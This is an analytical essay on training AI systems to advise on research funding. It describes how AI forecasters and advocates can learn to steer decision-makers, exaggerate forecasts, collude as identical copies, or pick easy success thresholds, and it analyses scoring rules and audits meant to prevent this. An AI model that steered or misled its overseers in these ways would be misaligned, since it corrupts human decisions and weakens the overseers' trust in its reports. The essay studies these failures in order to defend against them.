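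One remedy was to move the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. This greatly reduced the problem. In research, this would mean moving advocates between directions, so that an advocate that won money for direction A would later depend on the success of direction B. But the remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommendation system. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed readers' interests more. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% caused this extra change, so a weak system might pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail.

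A post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein explains why good performance in training on historical data is weak evidence that a system will ignore its influence on outcomes. The data contain no cases in which the system's own answer changed the outcome, so a system that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could do equally well. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that many training methods would produce systems that consider each forecast in isolation, which would make them safer, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

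Hudson also studied how steering develops once a system has started to learn it. In a small simulation, a model forecast the results of eight actions, and a decision-maker favoured those with the best forecasts. Training rewarded the model for accuracy on the chosen action and took account of its influence on the choice. The model became more accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all eight rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

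The errors reinforced themselves. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more the model gained by steering the decision-maker away from that action. Correcting the forecast could also lower the model's score by making the action more likely. In research, the same process would make forecasts about an unfunded direction like B steadily less reliable. Hudson built the forecasts' influence on decisions into the training, so the simulation doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to steering.

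### Rewards that arrive years later

Research may be too slow for much of this to matter. A direction can take years to succeed or fail, and by then developers will probably have replaced the AI system that argued for it. Luck also makes the effect of rhetoric hard to detect.

Suppose a rhetorical device raises A's chance of winning the money from 30% to 38.6%, and the advocate earns a point only if A wins and succeeds. The expected difference in reward would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, only after nearly 500 funding decisions with the device and as many without it. If the advocate were rewarded for the verdict alone, about 240 decisions of each kind would be enough, and the rewards would come immediately.

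This objection is a good one for something like a new reactor design, but it is weaker for AI research, where an experiment may take only days. Anthropic's agents raised their score from 0.23 to 0.97 within five days, and a laboratory could run many contests between small projects of that kind.

For slower research, developers might reward early signs of success, such as citations and further grants. Attention and past funding affect these signs more than they affect discoveries, so an advocate trained on them would gain more from persuasion than one rewarded only for the final result. A laboratory could also select for late results without training on them directly, by repeatedly copying the advocates with the most successful records.

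Little direct evidence yet covers long delays between advocacy and reward. El and Zou trained their models with immediate feedback, and in the cooperation game of Krueger and colleagues the benefit came one round later. Neither experiment shows that an advocate would learn anything from a reward five years away. The more immediate risk is that developers will use a measure that is available sooner but easier to influence.

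### Who sets research priorities today

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its AI agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is OpenAI's own account, and Fortune (2026) described the company as careful to stress that humans remain in charge.

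The share of output is an imperfect measure of influence, because a one-page recommendation can matter more than a thousand pages of code. OpenAI also found that the agents' output grew between January and August 2026 in every category of research work, including analysing experiments and communicating findings. An agent's summary could therefore affect which direction people choose, even if nobody asked the agent to argue for one.

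Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's describes training AI advocates by rewarding them when the directions they argue for succeed. Anthropic's agents proposed and tested their own ideas, but humans chose the problem and how to score the results. The argument that such training would reward persuasion therefore relies on calculations and on experiments with other tasks.

Laboratories may come under pressure to let AI systems choose more of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models, such as deception. The agents did no better when they started from human ideas, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner took as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But those agents could test one idea after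 another on the same public benchmarks, whereas a funder that can afford only A or B has no such test for the direction it turns down.

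## AI judges of research and the outcomes they learn from

Developers can train an AI system to judge which of two research ideas will do better, rather than to argue for one. Such a judge needs many examples with known answers, and researchers have taken those answers from citation counts, benchmark results and experts' preferences. Past funding and attention may have influenced all three.

### Inherited bias and induced incentives

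Suppose past funders always backed directions like A in the running example. A alone succeeded in 51% of cases and B alone in 6%. If developers exclude the ties, A wins about 89% of the remaining comparisons. A judge trained on these records will learn to prefer A, although B would do better with the same money. The judge inherits this bias because past resources shaped its training labels (the answers that training treats as correct).

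When developers train an AI judge once on old papers, they reward it for matching records that its answers can't change. The judge can therefore inherit a bias from those records, but its training gives it no incentive to make a research direction succeed by steering money to it.

An induced incentive is a reward for judgments that help make themselves come true. It can arise only if the judge's picks affect which research gets resources and developers then retrain the judge on the results. Without retraining, a funder who follows the judge repeats the old mistake, but the judge learns nothing from it. If the picks don't affect resources, retraining only gives the judge a newer set of inherited biases.

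Once both conditions hold, rewarding a judge for accuracy can favor the wrong choice. Suppose direction C has a 70% chance of success with funding and 40% without, while direction D has an 80% chance with funding and 5% without. The funder backs whichever direction the judge picks, and the two results are independent.

| | Judge picks C | Judge picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that only C succeeds | 66.5% | 8% |
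| Chance that only D succeeds | 1.5% | 48% |
| Judge's accuracy, ignoring ties | 98% | 86% |
| Expected number of successes | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The judge is more accurate if it picks C, because D almost always fails without the money, but the funder would be much better off with D.

How strongly the judge learns this depends on the training method. Refitting the judge to the latest records treats the results as fixed, so it mostly entrenches the judge's existing preferences. Reinforcement learning on the results of its own picks would directly reward choosing C, as would testing several judges and keeping the most accurate.

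AI agents' judgments do not yet seem to decide which major research directions get resources at the largest AI companies. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI agents' research judgment, cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR that covered agents inside four leading companies. METR saw no sign that these companies were leaving their research priorities or budgets to agents.

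### Citations as a reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and period. They trained a judge on the titles and abstracts, rewarding it for picking the paper with more citations. In tests, the judge has to pick the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best version scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before this training and slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. It did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. The main comparisons are with other AI models, so they don't show whether the judge is better than an experienced researcher.

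Matching the papers by field and date removes the advantages of large fields and older papers, but not the effect of funding on topics within a field. A well-funded topic attracts more authors who cite one another. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations, so citations that result from funding count as much as any others.

Two tests examined whether fame could explain the results. One used 541 pairs of papers linked to the same professor, and the other used 245 pairs on similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than which authors and broad topics are popular. But neither test matched the papers by funding. A professor's best-funded project may lead to more follow-up papers than a side project, and those papers will cite it.

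The judge was also good at predicting which papers got higher scores from conference reviewers and which got more attention online. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that its judgment generalises, but we would expect the same results from a judge that had learned what researchers currently find exciting. In one example, its reasoning included "citation momentum", which may help to forecast citations but isn't a reason to think the research is better.

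Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator read a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained generator's 81.5% of the time. But a generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge reached 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the ideas, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

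The generator can inherit one bias from the judge and another from its starting papers, which were already popular. There was still no induced incentive, because the judge stayed the same and the training used no citations to the new ideas. There would be a feedback loop if researchers won grants for those ideas and cited one another's papers on them, and the next judge were trained on those citations.

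### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare methods. Publicity can't directly raise a method's score, which makes benchmark results a better label than citations. But a team can still raise its score by using extra money to train a larger model or extra time to try more settings.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks. They also gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while general-purpose models did no better than chance.

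They also recruited 25 experts in language processing and compared them with the system on 45 pairs. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised the experts' score to 60.0%, two pairs behind the system. The sample is too small to show that the system beats the best experts.

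Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, which avoids many differences in experimental setup. But a paper's authors have usually invented one of the methods they compare, so they have a reason to tune it more carefully and may be less likely to publish if it loses. A judge could then score well by recognising which method the authors had invented.

Because papers may describe rival methods briefly or unfairly, Wen and colleagues based each rival's description on the paper that introduced it. Human checkers removed comparisons with an unfair setup. The system was also about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it wasn't simply choosing the newer one. But none of these checks measured how much tuning each method received. If extra tuning made the weaker method win, it would still be labeled the better one.

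Another test added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and the system's accuracy held up, so a famous name doesn't easily sway its judgments. The test can't determine whether those laboratories' larger budgets had helped their ideas win in the training data.

The most informative test, though a small one, used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. Recruited researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and they probably had less at stake in the result than authors promoting their own method. The system judged 21 of the 33 pairs correctly, and tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

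In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They trained a fairly small model that scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, under a scoring rule where chance was 25%. Their pairs can compare results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided because the setups may differ. Suppose method Y is two points better than X when both use models of the same size, but the team behind X can afford a larger model that adds five points. X will then lead Y by three points on the leaderboard, and the judge will be trained to favor X, although Y is the better method.

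The main robustness tests covered the length, date and wording of the descriptions, but not the computing power behind each result. Nearly all the trained versions strongly favoured newer ideas among the pairs with the largest score gaps. Mule and colleagues suggest that this is because the data were unbalanced and recent ideas are often stronger. Newer entries may also have had more computing power behind them. One version gave an idea's recency as a reason for some of its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates.

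The model lost its lead over GPT-5 on 705 pairs from outside language processing, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%. Much of what it had learned may therefore have been specific to the leaderboards in its training data.

Mule and colleagues propose using such judges to reward AI research agents, and note that new results could keep improving the judges. If both were done and agents tested only the ideas that the judge liked, its next round of training would contain no results for the ideas it had rejected. Their own study used only existing leaderboard results.

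### Expert preferences

Many AI safety proposals have no benchmark that could settle which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used experts' preferences instead. An AI system wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

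Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but agreement was 68% for revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other, out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% by another estimate that covered only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and almost every model's score was within the range that chance could explain.

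Funding may have influenced these labels by shaping the researchers' judgment, but not by making one proposal succeed, since nobody carried out the proposals. The researchers learned what good safety research looks like in a field where some directions had received far more money and attention than others. A panel of AI researchers in 1975 might have confidently preferred symbolic AI to neural networks, and a judge trained on their choices would have learned the same preference.

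Filtering out uncertain judgments may strengthen this effect. It makes the labels a more reliable record of what experts think, but it may also remove cases where an unpopular direction has a serious chance of being right. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier judgments, the models often relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Those clues could help a model predict the researcher's preferences without improving its judgment of research.

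### Avoiding a presumed right answer

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of journals and conferences, and networks of contacts more than quality. They also do not treat researchers' own choices as correct. They gave eight AI models a project's goal and results, followed by two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and the other from a similar paper.

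The models consistently chose the authors' option in 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a small pilot, people chose it in 61.1% of their answers, but each person saw the options in only one order, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Trehan and Chopra report agreement with the authors as a description of the models' preferences, not as a measure of accuracy. This avoids rewarding models for copying the authors, but it can't show who was right when they disagreed.

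Kanke's study avoids part of the problem by obtaining results for every option. Six AI models, working alone or in teams, read seven recent papers, and each time proposed five small experiments, forecast their results and ranked them. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, within the same limits on computing power and time. A low ranking therefore couldn't reduce an experiment's resources, and the proposing models knew that every experiment would run.

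The models' first choices matched the experiment that three AI auditors judged most valuable more often than random picks did. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiments the models had written first. The auditors' judgments may be biased, and an experiment that takes at most 45 minutes on one processor can't show how a large research programme would turn out.

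The results also show why an agent shouldn't set its own standard for success. Four of the proposals tested nearly the same claim, and all three AI reviewers thought the results supported it each time. Three had required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required eight and failed. An agent rewarded for passing could improve its record by choosing easier thresholds.

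### Do AI agents follow the prevailing direction?

If AI agents follow one another, a research direction that is popular early could attract most of the work before anyone has tested the alternatives. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own questions, run experiments and read one another's papers. The study includes safeguards against herding but doesn't measure how much herding occurs.

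New agents spend their first 20 rounds without contact with the others. A supervising agent then keeps each one on its own research direction for at least 60 rounds. The agents also review their work every 50 rounds, and some of the prompts include a question about whether an agent is merely following "the prevailing direction pursued by other agents". Without the supervisor and the reviews, the share of a published paper's findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents also changed projects sooner, and Du and Chung attribute the drop to this loss of persistence, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards reduced herding.

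*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is more directly about imitation. It links the loss of variety in agents' ideas to how closely the agents are connected, and describes how they are drawn to a consensus that only looks rigorous.

Agents can also converge without copying one another. In one Station task, they often tried to improve a network's memory, where a score gave quick feedback, instead of explaining how the network forgets. In Kanke's study, 44% of the proposed experiments matched ones that AI models had listed as obvious follow-ups. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, produced eight separate sets of proposals, and all eight began with the same check. Trehan and Chopra found that in 24 of their 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the same alternative to the authors' choice.

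Isolating agents from one another would not prevent this kind of convergence. A funder who consulted several AI judges might mistake their shared preferences for independent support and give all the money to one direction.

Greater variety alone would not make the directions worthwhile. An author of one of the papers used to test Station rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused too much on minor details. These scores reflect one expert's preference, and the expert may have favoured questions close to the paper's own.

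## Payment rules for advice that is acted on

A funder choosing between A and B wants to know how likely each is to succeed if funded, not just which one an adviser recommends. The funder could ask the adviser to forecast both, fund the direction with the higher forecast, and later pay the adviser according to that forecast's accuracy. Proper scoring rules reward honesty about events that a forecast can't affect, but here the forecasts determine which direction is funded and therefore which forecast is checked.

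### Why accuracy can pay for a bad choice

In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Hudson restates, one option has a 50% chance of a good result and the other has a 25% chance. The funder takes whichever has the higher forecast and pays the adviser the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the actual result. If the adviser is honest, the funder takes the first option and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser claims that the first option has only a 20% chance but forecasts the second honestly, the funder takes the second and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56.

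The adviser gains because the worse option is easier to predict. The lie costs nothing, since nobody ever tests the claim of 20%.

Squared error leads to the same result. An honest forecaster's average squared error is p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success, so it is 0.25 for the 50% option and 0.19 for the other. In the running example it is 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B, so an adviser paid for accuracy would happen to prefer the better direction. But if the chances of success were 30% and 20%, the errors would be 0.21 and 0.16, and the adviser would prefer the worse direction. Whenever both chances are below 50%, the adviser earns more on average if the direction less likely to succeed is chosen.

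Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the funder always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all results alike, so the funder doesn't have to say which ones are desirable. Their fairly modest standard required that the adviser do best by getting the best option chosen and being honest about it, but allowed errors about the other options.

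Adding more advisers doesn't help by itself. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which open one prediction market for each option and cancel the trades on every option that isn't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of making a profit at two thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really one third, and agrees with the market's estimate for wind.

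If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the solar trades are cancelled. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn about 0.22 points on the quadratic score for the correction. So the trader can profit from correcting the forecast only by getting the company to make the worse investment.

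A funder can avoid the problem in the theorem in three ways: by not always taking the option with the best forecast, by saying which results are desirable, or by scoring several advisers jointly.

### Leaving every direction a chance

Chen and colleagues fix decision markets by having the funder choose at random, with every option having some chance of selection. The funder then divides each score by the chosen option's probability of selection.

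Suppose the funder gives B a 90% chance of the money and A a 10% chance. The funder then scores the forecast for A in one case out of ten, with the penalty multiplied by 10, and the forecast for B in nine cases out of ten, with the penalty multiplied by 1.11. An honest adviser's average penalty is therefore 0.24 for A plus 0.16 for B, or 0.40, the same as if the funder had backed and scored both directions. This total is the same however the funder splits the chances, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. If the adviser forecasts 90% for A, the average squared error on A rises to 0.33 and the total to 0.49, even if the forecast persuades the funder to swap the two chances.

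Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that the assistant never marks some questions, they will neglect those questions. If every question might be marked, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have equal reason to work on all of them.

They also prove that a decision market can't do without the random choice. Suppose the funder would never back A after hearing a certain set of forecasts. An adviser who thinks A has a 60% chance and one who thinks it has a 10% chance would then expect the same payment for submitting those forecasts, so no payment rule could make honesty the best policy for both. (Exceptions exist when there is only one adviser, but Chen and colleagues doubt that they would be useful in practice.)

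In the running example, funding A 10% of the time lowers the funder's chance of success from 80% to 78%. That loss may be worth accepting to get honest forecasts, especially since the funder also learns from the occasional grant to A how the less favoured direction does with money.

The tenfold weight is a more serious problem. If A gets the money and fails after an honest forecast of 60%, the penalty is 3.6. If B gets the money and succeeds after an honest forecast of 80%, the penalty is 0.04. The adviser's pay therefore depends mostly on a few lucky or unlucky cases. The funder could reduce A's chance to 1%, which would keep the overall chance of success within 0.2 percentage points of always funding B, but the weight would rise to a hundred. Hudson notes that an AI system trained this way would need more data as the probabilities shrink. A laboratory that makes only five such decisions,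 with a 10% chance for the less favoured direction each time, has a 59% chance of never funding that direction.

Such a funder must also be willing to back A just after learning that B is better. Chen and colleagues concede that advisers may not believe the funder would do this. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. The problem is manageable when both directions are respectable, as A and B are, but not when one of them could cause a serious accident.

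Some evidence suggests that the method can work when decisions are frequent or tests are cheap. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scoring rules of this kind to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision, and the agents learned to solve the problem.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) ran a market in which social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two others picked at random, so every experiment had some chance of being tested. The replication rate was 83% in the top group and 33% in the bottom group. The traders could evidently tell stronger findings from weaker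 ones, but their prices couldn't affect whether a published finding was true. A market in research directions would also have to account for the possibility that a high price brings a direction the resources it needs to succeed.

### Paying advisers in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives up symmetry instead of certainty. The funder says how much each possible result is worth, follows the adviser's recommendation, and pays the adviser a share of the value obtained. The adviser then wants the best result on average, as the funder does.

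A fixed share is enough to get an honest recommendation. To learn the adviser's estimate as well, the funder can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the price rises steadily from 0 for the first sliver of a share to 1 for the last. An adviser who recommends B will buy until the price reaches 0.80, because a full share is worth 0.80 on average and each sliver up to that point is priced below that rate. The adviser buys 0.80 of a share, which costs 0.32 and pays back 0.64 on average, for an average profit of 0.32.

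An adviser who exaggerated B's chance by buying 0.95 of a share would expect a profit of only 0.31. One who recommended A could expect 0.18 at best. So the adviser does best by recommending B and revealing the 80%. (A real funder would scale all these amounts down, perhaps to a hundredth.)

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule always makes it pay to recommend the best direction, it can't also give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about anything except the expected value of following the recommendation. The funder can therefore learn little else about the result. Suppose the best direction could lead to any of ten results with equal probability, while another is certain to fail. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. A large enough payment for forecast accuracy would therefore make the adviser recommend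 the direction that is certain to fail.

When the only results are success and failure, the expected value determines the probability of success, so the restriction does no harm. But the funder still learns nothing about A except that the adviser thinks it is no better than B. The difference in their chances of success could be 1 percentage point or 20.

A funder can sometimes safely add a small payment for accuracy, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose an adviser earns one point for success, minus half the squared error. For two directions with 30% and 20% chances of success, honest forecasts then earn 0.195 and 0.12 on average, so the better direction pays more. If the adviser instead lost three times the squared error, the forecasts would earn −0.33 and −0.28, and the worse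 direction would pay more. When the only possible results are success and failure, any weight on the squared error up to one is safe. With more kinds of result, a payment for accuracy could still lead to the wrong choice between close options, but the funder would lose no more than the accuracy payment could be worth to the adviser.

Advisers must not be able to profit from failure. In an ordinary market, traders can sell shares they don't own and gain if the price falls. An adviser who sold shares at 0.50 in a direction with a 10% chance of success would expect to gain 0.40 per share, and would want the funder to choose that direction. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this restriction still applies when there are several advisers, unless some of them can't affect the decision.

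They also find that the funder can't generally pay advisers according to how much they changed the decision. An adviser who confirms that B has an 80% chance must expect to earn as much as one whose evidence overturns a plan to fund A. This is awkward for debate, which depends on someone working to find the flaw in the case for A. One remedy they suggest is to pay each adviser in proportion to what the funder would have paid beforehand for that adviser's information.

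If the funder needs more detailed forecasts, it can have one adviser choose the direction and receive shares, and pay another for accuracy in forecasting the result. This works as long as the forecaster can't influence the choice.

The hardest part of using shares in research is deciding what they are shares of. The funder would have to assign numerical values to a new proof, a useful method and an accident before knowing what the research will find. Hudson also points out that shares can fail if the result changes what the funder wants or the funder's ability to report it honestly.

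If the measure of success is wrong, shares pay the adviser to pursue the wrong thing. In the earlier example where publicity raised A's measured success rate to 85%, recommending A would bring a profit of 0.36, compared with 0.32 for B. Rules that pay for accuracy don't solve this problem, because the adviser honestly forecasts the inflated measure and the funder then picks A. But an adviser who owns shares also has a reason to inflate the measure further after the decision.

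Some advisers have other reasons to care which direction wins, as an AI investigator would if its reputation came from its work on A. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for their stake in the decision. If funding A were worth an extra 0.30 to the adviser, recommending A would bring 0.48 and recommending B only 0.32. Paying the adviser an extra 0.30 whenever the funder chose B would restore the adviser's preference for B. But the funder must know the size of the stake, and the original model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, although in research it does.

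### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson's solution lets the funder always back the best direction without saying what each result is worth. It needs at least two forecasters, who each predict how every direction would do if funded. After the funded direction succeeds or fails, each forecaster receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

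Suppose an advocate wants A funded and forecasts 90% for it, while a rival honestly forecasts 60%. Both give B its true 80%. In Hudson's basic version, the funder acts on the most favourable forecast for each direction, so A gets the money. The advocate's average squared error is 0.33 and the rival's is 0.24, so the advocate loses 0.09. If the advocate had been honest, B would have got the money and both forecasters would have had an average error of 0.16, so the payment would have been zero. B is easier to predict than A, but that no longer affects the payment, because it lowers both forecasters' errors equally.

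If the two agreed to exaggerate together, each would gain by breaking the agreement. If both forecast 90% for A, either could switch to 60% and gain 0.09 at the other's expense, and the other's forecast of 90% would still get A funded. If both instead understated B's chance as 50%, either could gain 0.09 by forecasting 80%, which would also get B funded.

Hudson proves that this reasoning works generally when every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In any equilibrium (a set of forecasts that no forecaster could profitably change alone), the funder picks the best option and all the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that zero-sum rules are the only symmetric ones with this property, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

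A funder might reasonably dislike acting on the most favourable forecast and ignoring the other. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the rest, so averaging needs either a small amount of random choice or forecasters who can coordinate against a dishonest one.

#### What the experiments found

Hudson's small simulation, in which ordinary training taught a model to steer decisions, also tested the zero-sum rule. One version scored the model against an identical copy of itself. The other randomly switched off parts of the model to get two different forecasts from it. In both versions, the model became more accurate about all eight actions, not just the chosen ones, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after those under ordinary training had levelled off.

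A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Scoring two different forecasts against each other reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suspects that using different forecasts led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. Scoring a model against an identical copy did about as well as removing the reward. The results changed little with a different scoring rule, with averaged forecasts, or with more than two forecasters.

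These results show that the incentive can work in training, at least in a world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Research directions are much harder to forecast, and two AI advocates may know quite different things about them.

#### Unequal knowledge and untested forecasts

If the advocate knows more than the rival, the incentive to steer funding can return. Suppose the rival wrongly thinks that A has a 30% chance of success if funded, while the advocate knows that it has 60%. Both correctly give B 80%. If the advocate is honest, B gets the money and the payment is zero. If the advocate claims 81% for A, A gets the money. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the advocate's average squared error, but the rival's mistake adds 0.09 to the rival's, so the advocate gains about 0.05 by getting the worse direction funded.

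A forecaster profits most from the option its rival is most mistaken about, so it has a reason to steer the funder toward that option. The last trader in the solar market faced the same temptation. Hudson names the assumption that forecasters have equal information as the main theoretical gap, although the experiments with two different forecasts from one model gave no sign of dishonesty.

The rule also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate about the direction that isn't funded. When B gets the money, nobody scores the forecasts for A. A very bad forecast for A is still risky, because a rival could get A funded to expose it. But the rival would have to forecast more than 80% for A, which adds at least 0.04 to its own error. Any forecast for A between 40% and 80% is therefore safe from this tactic. The funder would learn that B is better, but the forecasts could show it ahead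 by anywhere from zero to 40 points.

If the funder needs to know the size of the lead, adding a little randomness to the choice helps. Hudson shows that the random choice can be limited to options the funder would be willing to try after hearing the truth, so the funder need not risk a disastrous one. Another proposal is to fund whichever direction the forecasters disagree about. In theory this makes honesty about every direction strictly best, but even slight errors cause disagreement, so the funder would be choosing more or less at random.

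Collusion is a greater danger when the forecasters are AI systems. Suppose two copies of the same system both claim 90% for A. A gets the money, and neither copy loses anything because their errors are equal. Independent forecasters would each be tempted to break the agreement for a gain of 0.09, but identical copies might not be if both had some other reason to want A funded.

Developers who use this rule should also avoid rewarding advocates for winning. If A's advocate earned a point whenever A was funded and succeeded, winning would be worth 0.60 points, while the exaggerated forecast would lose the advocate only 0.09. The accuracy payments would have to be nearly seven times as large to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

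The number of options is less of a problem. A funder can split a long list in half, ask for forecasts about the best choice in each half, and repeat with the more promising half. A thousand detailed plans would take about ten comparisons. Hudson also describes a shortcut in which one forecaster predicts which plan the funder will choose, and the others then compare that plan with all the rest.

### What "if funded" includes

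Under most of these rules, forecasters predict how a direction would do if it were funded. Their forecasts should include the effect of the money, because the funder wants to know what the support would achieve. B's 80% can therefore be correct even though B would have had a 15% chance without support.

Stating the condition can also keep a forecast from defeating itself. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 infections, which leads a government to impose social distancing and so turns out wrong. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed only if the forecast can't affect the result except through the stated condition, and nothing else links the forecast and the result once the condition is known.

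"If funded" often fails this test in research, because a bold forecast may attract better scientists as well as money. Suppose B, once funded, has an 80% chance of success if the adviser forecasts 80%, and any other forecast moves the true chance a fifth of the way from 80% towards the forecast. Announcing 90% then raises the true chance to 82%. The adviser's average squared error falls from 0.160 to 0.154, so the adviser gains by exaggerating even though B is funded either way.

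One remedy is to make the condition more detailed, such as "if B gets the money, a team of ten and this much computing power". Hudson shows the danger of vague conditions with the example of a professor who asks only which restaurant to go to. A forecaster could still influence what the professor orders there, for instance by predicting disappointment so that the professor picks something cheap. But a more detailed condition is less likely to be met, so more forecasts go untested. The condition above also doesn't specify how good the ten team members are.

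Scoring forecasters against each other removes the gain in this example, because a more predictable result helps the rival's score as much as the adviser's. If the adviser announces 90% and a rival forecasts 80%, the true chance of 82% is closer to the rival's figure, and the adviser loses about 0.006 on average.

Boeken and colleagues propose another solution, which is to stop rewarding predictability. Average squared error has two parts:

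average squared error = (forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the result is. They propose paying forecasters according to an estimate of the first part alone. For example, if two independent projects have the same chance of success, the funder can multiply the forecast's error on one by its error on the other, which on average gives the first part. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero whether the direction is almost certain to succeed or has an even chance, so an adviser no longer gains by steering the funder towards predictable failures.

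This would suit a laboratory running many small experiments. It is much less practical for a large research programme, because nobody will run one twice and two teams working on the same direction usually learn from each other. It also leaves an adviser free to misdescribe the direction that doesn't get funded.

### Audits and proxies

A funder could also check the advice and punish dishonesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied audits that are more likely to catch a forecaster the further the forecast is from the truth. When the forecast affects the result, no penalty, however large, makes a forecaster completely honest under a strictly proper scoring rule, except in special cases such as a true chance of 50%. This is because a slight exaggeration brings a definite gain but hardly raises the risk of being caught.

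Large penalties make the exaggeration small. In the example of the bold forecast about B, an adviser who faces no audits does best by announcing 90%. If the average audit penalty is five times the squared distance between the forecast and 80%, the best announcement falls to 81.1%. If the penalty is fifty times the squared distance, the best announcement is 80.1%.

Chan shows that a fixed salary with audits removes the remaining exaggeration. The adviser no longer gains from a predictable result and can affect the expected payment only by being honest to avoid a penalty. But this assumes an auditor can tell how far a forecast was from the truth. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose audit costs on an algorithm. Like debate, an audit might expose a misreported experiment, but it couldn't reveal B's 80%.

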